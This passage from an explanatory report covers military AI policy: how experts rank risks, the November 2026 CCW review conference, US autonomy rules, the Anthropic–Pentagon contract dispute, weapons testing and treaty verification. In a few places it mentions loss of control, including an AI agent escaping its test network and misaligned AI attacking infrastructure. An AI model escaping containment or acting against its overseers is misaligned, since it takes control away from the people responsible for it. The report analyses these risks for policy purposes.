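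Still, both groups rank deliberate harm by people among the highest risks, and both take disinformation seriously. Their agreement is not fully independent, because the IST report's lead author also co-authored the MIT-led study, but one person among 272 would hardly change the results.

The practitioners and the specialists differ most over competition. The practitioners count a rival's AI overtaking America's among the main military dangers. The specialists see the race itself as the danger, because it leads developers and states to release unsafe systems. An American lead achieved by skipping tests would reduce the first danger and increase the second.

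### Dangers that fall between the categories

The MIT-led study has no category for an accidental war between states. An expert who feared one would have to divide that concern among competition, unreliable systems and interactions between AI systems, and none of those scores would show how serious the expert thought the risk was.

We similarly can't tell how the panel ranks autonomous weapons, because experts mentioned them under different risks. The study's weapons and cyberattacks category includes them, alongside malware and biological weapons. But one expert counted deaths from AI-enhanced drones in Ukraine under dangerous capabilities, and another mentioned secret programmes to develop autonomous weapons under failures of governance.

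Another danger, that a leader could use obedient machines against the country's own citizens, is hard to classify because nothing malfunctions. A drone would follow such orders unless someone had programmed it not to, but rulers have always needed many people to carry out repression, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, when hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, the KGB's Alpha unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

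Such a drone would pass every test of reliability, and its commanders would have full control of it. Measures against other risks could make this one worse. Making weapons more obedient reduces the risk that they act alone, but it also removes a check on whoever gives the orders. Restricting the most capable models to a few trusted organisations makes it harder for criminals to get them, but gives those organisations more power.

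The argument has weaknesses. Dictators have repressed people for centuries without autonomous weapons, so the machines may add less to a ruler's power than the argument implies. Drones also need technicians, spare parts and fuel or electricity, so a ruler would still depend on people who could strike or sabotage the equipment. Opponents can buy cheap drones too. But a few hundred well-paid technicians are easier to keep loyal than an army of conscripts, who may have relatives in the crowd.

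The specialists' high score for concentration of power only partly supports this fear, because their category also covers economic inequality and the dominance of large companies. One expert justified a rating by pointing out that ten companies, most of them in AI, make up 38 percent of the S&P 500 share index, which is a reason to worry about markets but has little to do with soldiers and police. Another imagined the largest AI companies selling personal data to a government that used it for surveillance, which is closer to the political danger. A third cited the treatment of the Uyghurs in China as a case where AI already does severe harm, but placed it in the discrimination category.

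Saeri and colleagues connect the category to a broader argument by Kulveit and colleagues (2025) that states and economies have so far needed people's work, thought and consent. If AI removes that need, strikes, boycotts and votes may lose much of their force, even if no leader plans a takeover.

Of the seven red lines in the IST survey, the one on mass surveillance had the least support. The issue has already arisen in the United States, where Anthropic broke with the Pentagon over domestic mass surveillance as well as autonomous weapons, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues.

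### Two risks that change places

Officials who agree on every fact can still rank two risks differently if they consider different periods. In an invented example, failures in use, such as strikes on the wrong building, kill 1,000 people every year, and an accidental war would kill a million. The chance of such a war is 0.02 percent a year for the first five years, then 0.2 percent a year as more armies adopt autonomous systems. On average, war would therefore cause 200 deaths a year at first and 2,000 a year later.

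| How the official counts | Failures in use | Accidental war | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next 5 years, all deaths equal | 5,000 | 1,000 | Failures |
| Next 20 years, all deaths equal | 20,000 | 31,000 | War |
| Next 5 years, deaths in a catastrophe count ten times | 5,000 | 10,000 | War |
| Next 5 years, only the official's own country counts | 250 | 400 | War |

The last row assumes that the official's country suffers 5 percent of the deaths from failures and 40 percent of those from the war.

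**The time horizon** alone reverses the order in the first two rows. The MIT-led study covered five years, which gives more weight to harms already happening. The IST asked about loss of control within ten years, catastrophe before 2050 and extinction within 50 years, so even its own forecasts are hard to compare.

The third row is for someone who gives extra weight to **harm that nobody can reverse**. After a mistaken strike, an army can correct its database and compensate the families, although it cannot bring back the dead. A large war could destroy the institutions that would do the repairing, and a ruler with an obedient machine army might never have to give up power. The MIT-led team had to decide how to weigh such harm when it designed its scale. It put permanent authoritarian rule at the same level as a million deaths, but concedes that such rule might belong nearer to 100 million.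 If so, the scale understates how bad concentration of power could be.

Rankings also depend on whether experts count harm to their **own forces or foreign civilians**, as the fourth row shows. The IST asked about threats to US national security, so a mistaken strike abroad counts mainly if it harms American interests. The MIT-led study covered harm to anyone. A general may therefore rank enemy swarm attacks first, while a humanitarian lawyer ranks the misidentification of civilians first, even if they agree on how often each will happen.

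Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements, but probably not those about accidental war. The example puts the later chance of war at 0.2 percent a year. If it were below about 0.13 percent, failures would rank first over 20 years. Because this kind of war has never happened, no expert can reliably tell those two figures apart.

The specialists' typical scores were fairly close, but they disagreed most sharply about the probability of catastrophe, especially from misalignment, dangerous capabilities and concentration of power, which have no historical record on which to base an estimate. On misalignment, one expert expected that by 2030 AI models would be able to complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, and that this would be enough for sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. Others replied that AI has no goals of its own and merely reflects human values.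 A third view was that many narrow systems would cause many smaller accidents, with serious damage but no single disaster.

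## What should come first: binding rules, testing or faster deployment?

By late 2026 a majority of governments in the UN talks wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, and people on every side of the debate wanted better testing. Faster deployment had made the most progress, because the US president and defence secretary could order it without anyone else's agreement.

What people want first usually depends on the danger they fear most. An official who worries about accidental war tends to want rules that rivals share, since a navy that holds back alone is exposed. Those who fear strikes on the wrong people put testing first. Someone who thinks falling behind would be worst wants weapons in the field soon and sees rules and trials mainly as obstacles. But a government that expects to lose an arms race also has a reason to want a treaty.

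Choosing between binding rules, testing and faster deployment does little to address misuse and loss of control. A treaty between states does not bind a criminal who runs ARTEX, and drone trials will not keep an AI agent inside its test network. Those dangers call for patched software, isolated test networks and controls on access to the most capable models, whatever governments decide about weapons.

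### Ban some weapons, restrict the rest

Most proposals for binding rules would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict how armies use the others. Human Rights Watch (2026) told the CCW's expert group in September that this structure was valuable, and urged states to adopt the draft text as it stood or in a stronger form.

The proposals differ mainly in what they would prohibit. A narrow ban would cover only weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. Using such weapons is already illegal, so the ban would add little beyond clarity. The ICRC (2026) would go further and ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. It would allow other autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military "by nature". A tank is military by nature, whereas a farmhouse becomes a lawful target only through its location, purpose or use, for example while soldiers are firing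 from it. A drone can recognise a tank by its shape, but a farmhouse's shape does not show who is inside. The ICRC has also long called for limits on how long autonomous weapons may search, how large an area they may cover and how many strikes they may make.

The table applies these proposals to weapons and attacks from earlier sections.

| Weapon | Under the ICRC's proposals |
|---|---|
| Phalanx firing at an incoming missile | Lawful, with restrictions |
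| Harpy searching for military radars | Lawful, within limits on time and area |
| A drone that looks for soldiers and attacks them | Banned, because it targets people |
| A drone that looks for a propane tank at a petrol station | Unlawful, because the tank is not military by nature |
| A drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has marked | Not covered, because a person selected the target |

Armies would give up the most under the ban on targeting people. Soldiers on foot are among the main targets of small drones in Ukraine, and jamming gives both armies a reason to let drones find them without an operator's help. If the accounts of Chasiv Yar and Zaporizhzhia are right, both sides have already tried something the ICRC would forbid.

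### Five days in Geneva

At a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the CCW had to decide what their expert group should do next. The group's old mandate, restated in the CCW's annual report (2025), was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". It left open whether the instrument would be binding. Most parties now wanted to negotiate binding rules, according to *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a Reuters report in The Moscow Times. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, citing Reuters, reported that the United States preferred a five-year mandate to work on a non-binding agreement.

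Under the consensus rule, one objection stops a decision. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, such as campaign groups. Russia had raised this at a preparatory meeting in September, where a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), records its delegate objecting to "accusatory, politicized statements" by non-governmental groups. He let them take part in that meeting if they kept to their specialist subjects, but said this set no precedent.

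Once the talks were under way, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted one within a year, according to Kommersant. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. That count may be too high, because the coalition wants a treaty and "open to" is a loose category. But if all 98 are parties to the CCW, the count could be almost a third too high and still leave a majority.

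Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed from there.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
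| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

Thursday's alternative would have restored the old mandate's verbs, so the majority would have gained almost nothing. On Friday the Russian head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Under the final text, the expert group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Jurist, a legal news service, the group has 2027 and 2028 to do this, and states will decide only afterwards whether the result is binding.

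Løvold supports a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but other accounts describe the same outcome. They differ on how much progress it represents. Kommersant reported that states had put the question off until 2028, while the Chinese edition of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, said they had agreed to draw up rules within two years. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

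The text supports all of these readings. A complete instrument is more than a set of elements, so the new mandate goes further than the old one. But Russia or the United States can block a binding protocol in 2028 as easily as in 2026. Even an adopted protocol would take effect only six months after 20 states had accepted it. The last two CCW protocols, on blinding lasers and on explosive remnants of war, each took about three years from adoption to entry into force. At that pace, a protocol adopted in 2028 would enter into force in about 2031 and bind only the states that had accepted it.

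### The objectors' reasons

On the day the conference opened, Konstantin Vorontsov, an arms control official at Russia's foreign ministry, said that existing international law fully covers autonomous weapons and that Moscow saw no need to revise or adapt it. In the remarks, which the state broadcaster RT carried, he considered new restrictions premature and wanted a mandate that took account of every party's position. The Russian Federation (2024) had made the same argument in a working paper two years earlier.

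The United States starts from a similar premise. In a 2024 submission to the UN, it wrote that humanitarian law "already provides the applicable framework of prohibitions and regulations". It wanted states to spell out how those rules apply to autonomous weapons, and had proposed draft articles with several other countries. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that at the expert group's session in March 2026, American diplomats again resisted fixed thresholds for human control that could constrain operations. The State Department also told Breaking Defense (2023) it feared that a treaty would hold back legitimate and even life-saving technology in the countries that obeyed it, and would not address the dangers of faulty algorithms outside weapons.

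Supporters of a treaty agree that existing law applies but doubt that it is specific enough. The duty to verify targets, for instance, does not settle whether a drone may search a town for an hour with nobody watching, and two armies could answer differently in good faith. The American idea of writing down how the law applies might close some of these gaps if the text were that detailed, but US resistance to fixed thresholds makes such detail less likely.

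The State Department's worry about countries that cheat is harder to answer. A government that gives up drones that hunt soldiers is at a disadvantage in battle if its enemy keeps them. The worry is weaker for rules that an army would want for its own protection, such as requiring every loitering munition to switch itself off after a set time. Both objectors also have an interest in the outcome, since Russia appears to be testing weapons that choose their own targets and the United States plans to spend heavily on autonomy. That interest helps explain their position but does not make it wrong.

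### Routes outside the CCW

States that want a treaty could negotiate without the objectors by starting talks through the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote, or by holding a separate conference open to any willing government. In a 2025 resolution, the Assembly supported the CCW process and asked the parties to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiation", as Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported. A year earlier, the Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution that set up extra consultations in New York.

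Countries negotiated the treaties banning anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 at separate conferences, after talks under the CCW had failed to produce comparable bans. The landmine talks took only about 14 months. But the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. Supporters of the treaty can reply that most countries did give up these mines and that casualties fell in the years after the ban.

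The better route depends on the danger. A treaty without the United States and China would do little to prevent a clash between their uncrewed boats. It could do more to keep weapons that target people away from smaller armies and armed groups, if countries that make parts and software joined and stopped exporting them for that purpose. Waiting for the talks in Geneva to produce a treaty keeps the great powers involved, but any of them can block an agreement there.

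### American rules

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026 to revise Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, and the 2023 text remains the public standard. Congress may know more than the public, because a law passed in 2023 requires the defence secretary to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days.

A revision could make the rules clearer, looser or both. Just Security argued in July for updating the definitions without rewriting them. An update could clarify whether a swarm may keep searching after the tank formation it was sent to attack has scattered. It could also drop the review by three senior officials, which would matter much more than the swarm question to a company waiting for approval. Those two points and any change to the testing requirements are the first things to check when a new text appears.

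The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, which guides staffs in choosing what to strike, offers a hint of where policy may be heading. In June the Russian state outlet Sputnik relayed Western press reports that a revised version kept the current rule that humans initiate actions, but described a possible future move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. In military terms, the person would move from in the loop to on the loop. The account deserves caution because it is second-hand and comes from a government that likes to portray the United States as reckless.

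Other orders have moved faster. According to Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, Hegseth created a single post to manage uncrewed systems and defences against them, and its holder reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership. Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command three months later.

Congress could set limits that the Pentagon cannot change by itself. The Senate's defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027 would put the review of autonomous weapons and limits on their use into law, so Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could not override them. Officials could no longer skip the review to save time. The bill was not yet law at the beginning of December.

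Congress has so far relied on a statement of policy to limit AI's role in using nuclear weapons, which is weaker than a prohibition. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 states that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to launch a nuclear weapon and prohibit killing by autonomous weapons without human authorisation.

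### Can a company refuse?

Companies can also set limits through their contracts, as Anthropic tried to do. It had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its model Claude ran on classified networks. Anthropic did not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days, which ruled out such exceptions.

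On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the two limits. The next day, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, allowing up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth said the same day that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government normally uses this designation for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit for spying or sabotage. When the war with Iran began on 28 February, Claude was reportedly still in use inside Maven.

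Anthropic sued in March, after the formal designation. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the government's measures and found that officials had probably punished the company for speaking publicly about the dispute. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under a different law. These interim rulings did not decide who should set the limits. In June NSPM-11's contract rules made much of the Pentagon's position general policy.

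Pentagon officials said they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement, but they objected to a private company deciding in advance which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. An officer under missile attack cannot stop to ask a supplier what its terms mean, and voters cannot remove a company's chief executive as they can a president.

Amodei replied that current AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that AI could assemble scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, which lawmakers had not foreseen. A company may normally decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe. Amodei still thought autonomous weapons might prove necessary for defence, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

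The dispute over weapons was therefore narrower than it looked. The Pentagon and Anthropic both said they wanted human involvement for now, but they disagreed about who should judge when a system was ready. Neither is an ideal judge, because the Pentagon wants the capability and Anthropic answers to its owners and customers, not to the public.

A single company's refusal is also easy to get round. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. By its account, the contract allows all lawful uses but bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Such a limit could weaken if the policy changes, which makes the revision of Directive 3000.09 more important, although OpenAI has said that its contract preserves the standards in force when it was signed. With freely available models, there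 is no supplier to enforce a limit.

### What independent testing would require

An independent evaluation needs testers who do not answer to the weapon programme's managers and can report bad results to Congress. They need the software version that troops will receive, along with its logs. They also have to choose the test conditions themselves, including jamming, decoys, bad weather and civilian vehicles that the developer has not seen. Ordinary crews should operate the system, because a test with the manufacturer's engineers shows little about how well a tired soldier will catch the system's mistakes.

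Frequent updates make testing difficult. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system's error rate is below 1 percent, testers need roughly 300 trials without an error. At ten trials a day, that takes a month. A developer who updates a drone every month would deliver a new version just as the testers finished with the old one.

An army could deal with this by letting developers update the navigation software after short checks, while keeping the software that chooses targets fixed until a new version has passed the full trials. This works only if the parts are truly separate, since a change in how the camera processes images can alter the input to the recognition program. The 2023 directive already requires new tests when a system's behaviour changes, for instance through machine learning.

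People who want faster deployment, including Bondar and Mande, have good reason to support such trials, because an unreliable weapon may end up barely used, as Patriot did in 2003. Critics of deployment support testing because a commander must be able to predict a weapon's effects in order to limit them.

People who agree on the need for testing still disagree about what results are good enough. If a drone picks the wrong target in 1 percent of attacks, an army that uses it for 10,000 attacks a month would make about 100 such mistakes. A general may find that acceptable because pilots make more, while a humanitarian lawyer may not, and no test can show who is right. Some campaigners would reject the drone even if it never made a mistake, because they object to a machine deciding to kill a person. Testing also does little to prevent accidental war, because nobody can test a system against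 a rival's secret software.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

The United States and China have made several statements about human control, with very different standing.

| Occasion | Content | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi in Lima, November 2024 | Humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' published accounts |
| Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, November 2026 | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" | China's published account |
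| The same meeting | Some "joint guardrails" are necessary | Trump's remark, without details |
| The same meeting | Humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI | Remark by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |

Only the 2024 statement appears in writing from both sides, and it is an account of a conversation, not a signed agreement. Bessent's version goes furthest because it covers all military decisions, but Voice of America did not find it in any written statement from the talks. It is also vague, because a person who switches Phalanx to automatic and an officer who spends 20 seconds approving a name on a list have both taken part in a decision.

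A practical measure, such as a channel for reporting AI incidents, may be more useful. The United States announced such a channel with China, along with a regular dialogue on AI, after an earlier summit in September 2026, according to Axios. It could have let the two governments speak within an hour of the 42-second clash between uncrewed boats, though it would not have stopped the clash.

### How anyone could check

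Limits on autonomy are harder to verify than limits on missiles, which inspectors can count. A software update can turn a drone with terminal guidance into one that chooses its own targets, and another update can reverse the change before an inspection. Governments will not give their code to a rival either, because the rival could use it to learn how to deceive the weapon.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists, proposed a way round this in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). It relies on a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing anything in the file produces a different string, and nobody can work out the file's contents from the string. A simplified version has four steps:

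1. The weapon's control system records what its sensors detected, who gave the order and what the order was.
2. The army computes a hash of that record and sends it to an international body, but keeps the record secret.
3. After a disputed attack, the army gives the record to inspectors.
4. The inspectors compute the hash again. If it matches the one on file, nobody has altered the record since.

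The method suits weapons that stay in contact with an operator. A drone that has cut its radio link cannot send a record, and the impact usually destroys its computer. For such drones, the army could deposit a hash of the software and the mission file before launch. A mission file checked against such a hash could have shown how autonomous the drone at Zaporizhzhia was.

A matching hash proves that a record is unchanged, but not that it was originally true or complete. A government could also launch unregistered drones or refuse to open its records. Wrecked drones would provide some check, because software that matched no deposited hash would suggest a breach. An army could prevent this check by encrypting its drones or making them erase their memory, although a treaty could treat such erasure as a violation.

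Rules about visible behaviour are much easier to check. If the United States and China agreed that uncrewed boats would stay 500 metres from other vessels and never aim fire-control radars at them in peacetime, either navy could detect a violation with its own sensors, without knowing whether a person or a program was steering.
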